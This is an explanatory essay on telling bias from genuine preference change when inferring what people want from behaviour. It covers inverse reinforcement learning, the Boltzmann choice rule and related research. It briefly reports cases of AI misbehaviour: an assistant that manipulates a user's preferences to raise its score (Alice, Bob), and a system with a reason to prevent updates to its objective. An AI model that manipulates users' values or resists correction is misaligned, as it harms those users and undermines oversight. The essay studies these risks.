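# Changing preferences: bias or genuine change when inferring what people want from what they do

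## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why change is a problem

Preference inference means using what people do to work out what they want. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, and AI researchers do it when they train a system to serve people who could never write down everything they care about. In both cases, an observer records behaviour and looks for the preferences that would explain it.

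Inferring what people want from what they do is harder when their behaviour changes. Suppose someone who bought meat every week for years stops buying it. They may have come to care about animals, read something about cholesterol, lost the income that paid for the meat, or taken up a fad diet they will later regret. The receipts look the same in every case, but a helpful observer would act differently in each. Someone who has come to care about animals wants no more meat, while someone following a fad might be glad of a reminder of what they used to enjoy. The difficulty is telling a change in what a person wants from an error in pursuing it.

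### Preferences, rewards and planners

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. Liking tea more than coffee is a preference in this sense, but simply liking tea is not. People's more lasting and general rankings, such as putting health before pleasure, are usually called "values".

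In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that whatever people pick is what they prefer. Under that definition, nobody could choose against their preferences, and there would be no biases to correct. Economists have mostly not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the more common view, a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so people can choose something other than what they prefer.

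A reward function represents a person's ranking of outcomes by giving each outcome a score, with higher scores for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so scoring tea 2 and coffee 1 is equivalent to scoring tea 100 and coffee 3. The person must still be able to compare any two outcomes and must not have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Most methods for inferring preferences also use the size of the gap between two scores to represent how strongly the person favours one outcome over the other.

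Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for what connects a person's reward function to their behaviour. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, a rule that fixes the person's action in each situation. The person's foresight, forgetfulness and confusion are all part of the planner. An observer sees at most the policy, so inferring the reward function requires an assumption about the planner.

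Planners fall short through bias and noise. A bias is a systematic departure of behaviour from what would best serve the person's preferences. Noise is unsystematic variation in choice that reflects neither a bias nor a change of preference. Collecting more observations averages out noise but not bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates systematic error with an experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism. Asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Since most people make the same error, polling more of them would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

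### From choices back to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but a great many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell favoured the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

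Copying the person would be simpler, but the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. To improve on someone's choices, though, the system needs a planner that accounts for which of those choices were mistakes.

Real people do slip, and if an observer insists that behaviour is optimal, a single slip is enough to rule out the reward function the person actually has. Most IRL algorithms therefore either accept that risk or adopt one of two noisier rules, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports. One of them is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational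 (implicit) choice*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is an option, r(c) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ available to the person. The number β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best option nearly every time. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form, because it adds the fewest assumptions about how someone chooses when an observer knows only that their choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best available reward.

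The observer applies the rule backwards, shifting belief towards the candidate reward functions that make the observed choice more probable. Evidence can come from much more than deliberate choices. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice, since the person could have left it running. They also treat a neat row of shoes by the front door as a sign that somebody cared enough to line them up. In such cases the observer has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and guessing incorrectly can make the inference wrong.

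### Tea and coffee

With two options, the rule makes the odds of picking tea over coffee equal to the exponential of β times the difference in reward (tea's reward minus coffee's), so the rewards affect the odds only through that difference.

Suppose someone drinks either tea or coffee each morning and picks tea on 8 days out of 10, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the observer sets β at 1, the reward difference that fits best is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39 in favour of tea. If the observer sets β at 2, the same ten mornings give a difference of 0.69. The observer therefore cannot tell from these choices alone whether the person has a mild preference and follows it carefully or has a strong one and follows it carelessly.

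The next month, the same person picks coffee on 8 days out of 10. Those days alone give a difference of 1.39 in favour of coffee. But an observer who assumes that preferences stay fixed pools all 20 days, which contain ten teas and ten coffees. The odds are then even, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the observer concludes that the person is indifferent. That is wrong for both months, and an assistant that relied on it would have no reason to fetch one drink over the other, even though the person had a clear preference each month.

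Longer records can make the problem worse. If the tea habit had run for 30 days at the same rate before the ten days of coffee, the pooled record would show tea on 26 days out of 40, and the observer would keep predicting tea after the person had switched to coffee. Discarding old data would fix this, but the observer could then mistake a bad fortnight for a change in tastes.

The data are evidence that something changed between the two months. A person who picks tea with a steady probability of 80 per cent will pick coffee on eight or more days in only about one of every 13,000 ten-day periods, so noise around a fixed preference for tea is a poor explanation of the second month. A model with a separate reward difference for each month makes the 20 choices about 47 times more probable than the pooled model does, which is a large advantage even allowing for its extra adjustable number.

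It is much harder to infer why someone switched from tea to coffee. The café may have raised the price of tea. The person may have barely tasted coffee before, like the film viewer in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), who is still learning which films they like and whose early choices are therefore a poor guide. Or the person may still prefer tea but keep choosing coffee because of a systematic error, which would leave the same record as preferring coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result that behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

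### Alice and the fast food

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case where the answer matters more. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

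The tea drinker left no instructions about coffee. Alice did leave instructions about fast food, which suggests that she saw this evening coming and did not trust herself with it. That counts in favour of refusing. On the other hand, she may know things now that she did not know then, and it is her dinner. What the assistant would do depends on why she is asking:

- Alice may be showing a bias. Her health still matters more to her, but food that is half an hour away gets more weight than her own ranking would give it. The assistant would refuse, as she asked it to.
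- She may have new information, say that her doctor has withdrawn the diagnosis. She wants good health as much as ever, and fast food no longer threatens it in the same way. The assistant would place the order and drop the rule.
- It may be a taste shock, a temporary change in how much an option is worth to her. After a double shift with no lunch, a hot meal is worth more tonight than on other evenings. The assistant might order this once and keep the rule for tomorrow, unless Alice made the rule with exactly such evenings in mind.
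- The request may be noise, a passing whim or a slip. The assistant would check with her before ordering and would barely revise its estimate of what she wants.
- Her preferences may have genuinely changed. She understands the risks as well as she did before, and now cares more about enjoying her meals than about the years a stricter diet might add. The assistant would order the food and retire the rule.

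One request is weak evidence for choosing among these explanations. If Alice prefers healthy food only as strongly as the tea drinker preferred tea, the Boltzmann rule gives her a one in five chance of picking fast food on any evening. She explicitly withdrew her earlier instruction, which makes a slip less likely, but someone with a strong craving would withdraw it too.

New information and genuine change lead Alice to place the same order tonight, but they can lead to different choices later. If the doctor rings back to say that the diagnosis was right after all, Alice will want her rule back if she had acted on the doctor's word, but not if she now puts pleasure first. An assistant that had recorded only "likes fast food" could not distinguish these cases, so it would serve her badly in one of them.

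An assistant that has to interpret a change in someone's preferences may also have helped cause it. Carroll and colleagues imagine that the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about health raised her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of how she got there, though this outcome might have horrified her when she gave the original instruction. Carroll and colleagues build a formal model of changing rewards that allows for this kind of influence.

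### Why AI developers face the question

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that most of this work treats human preferences as fixed. They cite a large body of research finding that how people value things changes with hunger, context, experience and stage of life. The assumption persists partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. If preferences are fixed, every new choice is more evidence about the same preferences.

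Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, makes the same assumption. Annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons using the two-option Boltzmann rule, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually set one β for all annotators and comparisons. Horter and colleagues point out that this treats every departure from the underlying reward as uniform random noise. If the annotators share a bias, the reward model learns it as though it were something they wanted.

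Other systems are designed without anyone asking how to handle changes in preference, but the design still determines how they are handled. A recommender that learns from clicks scores each recommendation by what the user wants when clicking. A developer who learns a reward model once and then optimises against it holds users to what they wanted when the model was learned. Carroll and colleagues argue that each arrangement in effect determines which of a person's successive preferences count. For Alice, the first would favour the fast food and the second would favour the rule, and neither result would depend on why she changed her request.

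The problem is most direct for assistants that keep months of conversation. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to measure how often everyday preferences change. Participants named a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may reflect mood on the day of the survey, because two ratings a fortnight apart cannot separate a lasting change from a taste shock. Still, an assistant that treated preferences as fixed over several months would often be wrong.

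Li and colleagues then tested language models on simulated users with six months of history each. One user likes Socratic discussion but starts to want direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and never announces the change. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually suits the old preference. All 25 models in the main test chose this outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. On average, it made up 29 per cent of their wrong answers, modestly above the expected 25 per cent. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time.

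Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent on a sample of 200 questions. They did no better when Li and colleagues gave them only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models could often use a change once they were told about it, but had trouble inferring it from the event. The test leaves out the harder half of Alice's case, which is judging whether someone's new behaviour is a lapse. Every change of preference in the simulated histories is genuine, because the software that generates them writes it in as such, and the correct reply always fits the current preference.

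## What counts as a change of preference

Of the five explanations for Alice's choice of fast food, only the last was a change in what she wanted. A genuine preference change is a change in how a person ranks outcomes that is not merely the result of new beliefs, new circumstances or errors. This definition is hard to apply because many other things change people's choices, and even what they say they want, without changing how they rank outcomes.

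*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) distinguishes three forms of genuine change. A new value can replace an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to believe that animals matter morally. It can join the old ones, as when someone who prizes courage starts to prize compassion too. Or a person can refine a value they already hold. For example, Clara once took honesty to mean never knowingly saying anything false, and later decided that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Refinement is the most contestable form, since Clara might insist that she had only worked out what honesty meant to her all along.

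### Changes that leave the ranking alone

New beliefs are the most common cause of behaviour that looks like a change of preference but isn't one. In Ammann's example, someone who likes chocolates and thinks there are some in a yellow box wants the box at hand. When they learn it is empty, they lose interest in it, though they like chocolates as much as before. Prices and incomes can also change what people buy without changing what they like.

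A person's skills are part of their circumstances, so learning a new one can change what they do without changing what they want. Someone who starts cycling to work after learning to ride may have wanted the exercise and the cheap commute for years.

Moods and bodily states are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who does not want an assistant to serve them breakfast because they have just eaten. They doubt that this, or a change that comes only from beliefs, should count as a change in the person's reward function. But their working definition of a reward function is whatever the best available learning technique would produce if applied to the person at that moment. If the technique cannot separate hunger from preference, a change in hunger will show up as a change of preference, so an observer with cruder tools will find more changes of preference.

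How long a change lasts is a useful but unreliable clue to whether it was a mood. Grief can take away someone's interest in food for months, and people can sincerely take up a cause and drop it within a week.

Pressure can also change behaviour without changing preferences. Ammann calls this "pretend" change and gives the example of a person acting at gunpoint. The behaviour usually stops when the pressure does. It may continue, though, if a genuine change follows the pretend one, as when someone who starts going to church to please their in-laws becomes devout.

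The last thing that can be mistaken for a change of preference is a value that was there from the start and has only now become apparent. Ammann proposes testing for this by asking whether the change could, in the relevant sense, have gone another way. For example, a child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that a state with a monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. Ammann counts the result as genuine change if experience decides between the two, but as the unfolding of a latent value if the adult view was bound to emerge.

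If a person could have ended up with different preferences, that is good evidence that a new preference came about. An inevitable outcome is only weak evidence that nothing changed, since nearly every toddler is bound to stop wanting to be carried everywhere, and that still looks like a change in what the toddler wants.

### Fundamental and derived preferences

Most of these cases depend on the distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. A derived preference depends on another preference and a belief. For example, someone might want the yellow box because they want chocolates and believe the box contains some. A fundamental preference doesn't depend on any other preference. Most people, for example, can't give a further reason for liking chocolate more than toffee.

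Decision theory separates the two by giving each possible consequence a score and weighting it by its probability. For example, Alice might score a healthy diet at 0, the pleasure of regular fast food at 4 and falling ill at −10. If she puts the risk of illness from fast food at 60 per cent, fast food scores 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she avoids it. If her doctor's new opinion lowers her estimate of the risk to 10 per cent, fast food scores 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3, so she orders it. If her estimate stays at 60 per cent but she comes to mind illness half as much, fast food scores 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so she also orders it.

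A fundamental preference has changed only in the second case. If the doctor withdrew the new opinion, the first Alice would return to −2 and stop ordering, while the second would stay at 1.

A change set off by information is not always derived. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He surely learned something from the crash, but it is hard to name a fact that would have led him to charity if his underlying preferences had stayed the same. The crash caused his new preference without giving him a reason for it in terms of the old ones. Their other examples include a workaholic who reorders their priorities after an illness, and a person with racist preferences who gives them up after becoming close to a neighbour of another background. The last example is less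 clear-cut, because racist preferences often rest on false beliefs, which friendship can correct.

Dietrich and List explain such changes by what is salient to a person. An option has many dimensions, and only some of them move the person at a given time. If S is the set of dimensions that currently do, the utility of an option x is

u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the dimensions j in S

where vⱼ(xⱼ) is the value the person puts on where x lies along dimension j. Preferences can change when S changes, even if every vⱼ stays the same and the person learns nothing.

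Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate a similar model with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. When both properties matter to the person in their example, they prefer a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, that preference reverses, even though the person may know all along which cake is healthy. Health might likewise stop being salient to Alice for one evening, when she has a craving, or permanently, when her priorities have changed. The model can describe both cases, but it doesn't classify either as an error.

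### Opera, parenthood and conversion

A person who found opera tedious at 20 has a season ticket at 50. The economist Alfred Marshall thought that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, reply that the taste can stay constant. In their account people do not want concerts as such. They want something they call music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

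M = f(t, K)

M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and K is "music capital", the skill built up by earlier listening and education. If an hour at the opera gives a novice one unit of appreciation and a veteran three, the novice needs an hour per unit and the veteran needs 20 minutes. The veteran consumes more appreciation because each unit now takes less time.

This is partly right, since a listener who can follow the plot and tell a good soprano from an average one gets more out of an opera. But nobody can measure appreciation separately from the listening it is meant to explain. Ammann makes a related objection with the example of Garry, who learns to love poetry. One could say that Garry always wanted pleasure and has found a new way to get it. But one could find a fixed deeper want behind any change, and knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help predict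 whether he will take to jazz next.

It seems more useful to ask what the novice wanted. If the 20-year-old would have liked to enjoy opera but heard only noise, most of what they have gained is skill. If they thought opera lovers were wasting their lives, and now plan their holidays around festivals, what they value has changed too. Ammann also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose account of aspiration fits many real listeners. An aspirant partly grasps why something is good and sets out to become someone who values it fully. This is a genuine change that the person directs.

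New parents change in many ways at once. Going to bed at nine because the baby wakes at five is a response to circumstances. Discovering that small children are funnier than expected is new information. The remaining change is that the child now comes ahead of a career that used to come first. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Ammann also discusses, counts parenthood among "transformative experiences", which change people in ways they can hardly foresee. This is a problem for the usual test of a derived preference, which is to ask what the earlier self would have wanted given the facts, because the earlier self could not have known the fact that matters most here, what it is like to have this child.

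The parent may have held a conditional preference all along, to put a child first if they had one. Many people would say this about themselves in advance, and for them the birth only met the condition. A person who fully intended to return to work within a month, and then could not bear to go, is a better candidate for genuine change. Predicting a preference is also different from already holding it, since a person can foresee that parenthood will make them stop caring about their research and dread parenthood for that reason.

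A religious convert who starts giving a tenth of their income to the poor might fit any of the models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. In the first, every change of preference comes from new information. This would suit a convert who always wanted to do God's will and has now seen evidence of what it is. The second also allows changes in prior beliefs, meaning what the person found plausible before seeing the evidence. The third and most general adds changes in fundamental desires, and would suit a convert who has come to care about the poor for their own sake. If the convert later loses their faith and stops giving, that favours one of the first two models. If they keep giving, their desire to give is fundamental by then, but it may have started as a desire derived from their faith and continued after the faith was gone.

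### One long-run function, or values that change

So far the question has been whether a particular preference changed. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley, raised a more general question in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), offering two ways to describe people whose values depend on their environment.

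On one description, a person has a single, very long-run utility function that determines what they should want in each environment. It never changes, but they have only some idea of what they value in the world as it is and almost none of what they would value in a very different one, so Shah calls them "super biased". "Ignorant" might be a better word, since their behaviour today may serve them well. On the other description, a person's values are the narrower things they want now. An observer can try to infer these, allowing for ordinary biases, and then needs a separate account of how they change. Shah thinks people normally mean the narrower things when they talk about values.

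Shah's example is voting in a world where people can copy their minds as software. If every copy gets a vote, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah thinks this outcome seems bad, but that present egalitarian values probably imply it, because people have not thought the matter through.

A voter believes today that everyone should have an equal vote. Once people can be copied, she decides that all the copies of a person should share one vote. If she has a long-run function, it presumably always gave a low score to elections won by copying. "An equal vote for everyone" was a good summary of that function only in a world without copies, so her later view corrects a mistake and her preference never changed. If her values are instead what she wants at the time, she once wanted equal votes for everyone, copies included, and then came to want something else, without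 being mistaken either time.

If she asked an assistant now to draft voting rules for that future world, the two descriptions would lead it to do different things. An assistant that targeted the long-run function would try to work out what she would think of copies and write that into the rules, even if it went against the principle she has just stated. If it targeted her present values instead, it would write the rules she asks for, keep them easy to amend, and consult her again when copying became possible.

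Shah prefers systems that do what people want now and develop along with them. One reason is that people have no experience that prepares them to judge a world with copied minds, so a function inferred from their present behaviour is likely to go wrong there in unpredictable ways. Re-estimating the function periodically does not fully solve this. Shah points out in the interview that a system that maximises today's function has a reason to prevent the next update, and it may start long projects that are difficult to stop once people's values have changed.

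Whether there is a long-run function to discover depends partly on Ammann's question of whether the change could have gone otherwise. Suppose the voter settles on a shared vote because she happened to hear an argument about fairness first. If she had first heard one about the dignity of each copy, she would have kept equal votes and wanted a limit on copying. In that case, there was no single verdict for her to discover. A defender of the long-run function could reply that the order of the arguments is one of its inputs, so it gives a different verdict for each order. But the same reply could be made about any such change, which is a reason for some suspicion.

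### Turning every change into a fixed preference

The repair rests on a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. How a person evaluates an outcome depends on the outcome, s, and on the condition the person is in, θ (theta). This covers their mood, beliefs, skills, memories and anything else about them that affects the evaluation.
2. If the same outcomes come to rank differently, θ must have changed.
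3. For each θ there is a reward function that gives the person's scores in that condition. Write it R_θ(s).
4. Put θ into the description of the state and define one function over the larger state: R(s, θ) = R_θ(s).
5. This function never changes, and it gives the same scores as the old functions did at every moment, so it predicts the same choices.
6. Any record of changing preferences is therefore equally a record of a fixed preference and a changing θ.

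For the tea drinker who switched to coffee, the single function needs four scores. Tea gets 1.39 and coffee 0 in the first month's condition, and the two scores swap in the second month's. The steps are all correct, but the single function is no simpler than the two separate reward functions, which contain the same four scores.

The claim that preferences never really change still requires a reason to favour the fixed description, and Stigler and Becker offer one. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". They argue that economists stop investigating once they attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste, whereas economists who hold tastes fixed have to keep looking for the prices and incomes that explain it. They grant that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations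 are.

Their version is much stricter than the six steps. It requires θ to work through skill, accumulated experience, prices or income, and the underlying tastes to be the same for everyone. These restrictions let them make claims that could turn out false. They suppose, for example, that heroin users want euphoria and that each dose reduces their capacity to produce it. If the amount of euphoria people want is not very sensitive to what it costs them, they will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should therefore do little to reduce addicts' use. They explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, so there should be fashions in clothes, which other people see and which wear out quickly, and none in car pistons.

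The unrestricted argument makes no such predictions, because some θ fits whatever a person does. The redescription is therefore informative only if some behavior could refute it, in which case it is not always available.

Dietrich and List examine a restricted version in which only information ever changes, and find several problems. A person would need to have already given some probability to every possibility that later influenced them, so nobody could be won over by something they had never conceived of. The restricted version also can't explain why people guard against their future selves. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside, but he would have no need to if only his information could change. And because learning rules possibilities out for good, it is hard to explain people who switch back and forth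 unless the modeller adds an enormous number of possibilities, which keeps the person's preferences fixed but makes their mind implausibly complicated.

Dietrich and List look more favorably on another way to keep preferences fixed, defining them over options as the person perceives them. On this view, the bar changes how the man sees the wine, but not how he ranks wines as he sees them. This fits the same choices as their own model of shifting salience. The two differ only in their account of the man's mental process, and Dietrich and List suggest that psychological evidence may be needed to choose between them.

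### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues object to the redescription for a different reason. If θ is part of the state and a system acts to maximise R(s, θ), its actions can change θ. The person may then judge the same action differently before and after it, and the formula doesn't specify which θ to use.

The obvious rule is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and exposing him every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total converts him. Bob's original preferences would give the same three exposures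 a total of −300.

Scoring each step by the person's current condition is thus a substantive choice, one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and it can reward a system for changing people. If we read R(s, θ) as leaving that choice open, the formula doesn't answer the question. Requiring a fixed function doesn't help either, because Carroll and colleagues prove that any answer can be written as one, by adding the whole history to the state and awarding the total at the end. For example, the function is fixed whether it judges everything by Bob's original standards or by the conspiracy theorist's.

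The missing rule cannot come from the scores either. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge now, but once she has some energy she will favour nudges, including for times when she is tired. Her case has the same scores as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, though Carroll and colleagues add that nudging Diana could be paternalistic.

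If we add 100 to both of the tea drinker's scores for the second month, coffee gets 101.39 and tea gets 100. Every predicted choice stays the same as long as the choice of drink does not itself alter θ, because the Boltzmann rule uses only the difference between the scores of the drinks on offer that morning. But a system that maximised the total score would now have a strong reason to turn tea lovers into coffee lovers. If we subtracted 100 instead, it would have a reason to prevent the switch. The person's choices between drinks can't show which scores are right, because the person never chooses between being a tea lover with tea and being a coffee lover with coffee.

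Philosophers call a ranking of that kind an extended preference. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, define extended preferences, very roughly, as preferences over situations whose description includes agents' preferences, and trace them to work in the 1950s on comparing the well-being of different people. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that economists mistakenly treat what causes a preference as something the person has a preference about. This mistake led people to think that everyone must have the same extended preferences, which could therefore serve as a basis for comparing well-being. Broome holds that the comparison needs a different basis. It is easy to make the same mistake with R(s, θ). A childhood in a tea-drinking family may have caused someone to prefer tea, but they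 may have no view on whether it is better to have had such a childhood.

### Where the description matters

Some of the disagreement is only about words. If two descriptions predict the same choices and give the same score to every whole course of events, an assistant will do the same thing under either. For example, whether we say a new mother has changed or was always going to put a child first makes no practical difference, as long as nobody is deciding whether to help the change along.

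One real difference is in how an assistant should treat old evidence. If the voter has a single long-run function, her statements before and after copying are both evidence about it, and the assistant should try to find a function that fits both. If her values changed, the earlier statements are evidence about what she used to want.

A second question is how far an assistant may overrule her. The long-run function gives it a reason to act against what she says today for the sake of something she does not yet know she wants. Acting on that reason would require a good deal of confidence in the function, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could have it. One would need either a complete model of a person's biases or a way to question that person when perfectly informed and calm. They think neither is achievable, and they question whether a "true" reward function exists at all.

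Whether we describe preferences as fixed or changing can also determine whether protecting someone counts as harming them. Stigler and Becker conclude that a person who takes heroin with an accurate idea of what will follow is better off than if somebody had prevented it. That follows if one fixed utility function covers the person's whole life. But if heroin changes what its users want, a person may rank the same life differently before and during the addiction, and whether they are better off depends on which ranking we use.

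In the six-step argument, a skipped lunch, a trained ear, a threat and a religious conversion are all changes in θ, but Alice's assistant has to treat them differently. It should feed her tonight, resist the threat if it can, and perhaps respect the conversion for years. Even with everything in θ, someone still has to say which parts of Alice's condition should count towards what is good for her and which only interfere with it.

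## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Alice's behaviour can't settle which parts of her condition should count, even for an assistant that knows everything she would ever do.

### Many explanations of the same behaviour

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, even for situations that never come up, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as this person does.

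For a person who always picks tea over coffee, at least three very different pairs are compatible:

| Planner | Score for tea | Score for coffee | Why the person picks tea | Which drink they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | 1 | 0 | Tea scores higher | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest score | −1 | 0 | Tea scores lower | Coffee |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | The scores play no part | Neither in particular |

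The anti-rational pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. The planner −p maps any reward function to the behaviour that p produces for the negative of that function, so (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The proof requires only an indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Any policy can be paired with such a planner, which makes it compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone puts no limit on what the person might want. Interviews don't help, because answering a question is also an action and the policy already includes it. For example, an anti-rational person who dislikes tea would drink it and say they like it.

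Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the gap between the best reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Adapting a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever an observer does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible regret. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and the drink they want scores 1 while the other scores −1. An assistant that always brings tea has a regret of 2 if the person wants coffee. An assistant that flips a coin scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whichever drink the person wants, and no other strategy guarantees a lower regret.

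Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, including one that remains even when the observer knows that the planner is noisily rational. Suppose a reward function grants a bonus for entering a café and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the person leaves. The bonus would not change anyone's behaviour, so *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that no amount of data from one environment can reveal whether it is there. Watching the person in other environments can reduce this ambiguity, but it cannot rule out the anti-rational planner, which can match the person's behaviour in every environment.

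Economists have the same problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey economic and machine-learning methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. They find that both kinds of method usually start by assuming that people choose rationally given their beliefs. In one study they describe, economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most Danes better off. If buyers systematically overlook fuel costs, the same purchases imply different preferences, and the estimate of who gains could change.

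A good fit to the data doesn't support the assumption that a person is rational. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a noisily rational model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person is biased, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not reflect what they want.

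### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

An obvious objection is that anti-rational and indifferent planners are silly, and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do whenever many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows.

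1. Take the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour.
2. A few more instructions apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy.
3. A few more turn the policy into an indifferent planner, "return this policy whatever the reward", and set every reward to zero.
4. Alternatively, a few instructions turn the policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A planner that picks the highest immediate score completes the pair. Reversing the planner and the scores gives an anti-rational pair.
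5. Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The pair we want the observer to find is probably longer. It has to contain all the facts about the person's biases, such as how much a random number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has a smaller effect for wine. It also has to separate bias from preference, and people disagree about where the boundary is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

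Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture, and it can be challenged. A reasonable account of a person is complicated, but so is the person's behaviour, which every compatible pair has to reproduce. If the reasonable pair were the shortest program that does so, the pairs in steps 3 and 4 would all be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter a good deal, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer of an earlier draft asked for an upper limit on these differences, since without one the result might mean little.

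This criticism applies less to the problem of the reversed reward function. An instruction to pick the lowest score is as short as one to pick the highest, and reversing the signs in a table of scores does not make the table longer. For a more realistic planner, the two versions might differ by a few instructions, but which is shorter could depend on the programming language. Length is therefore a very weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

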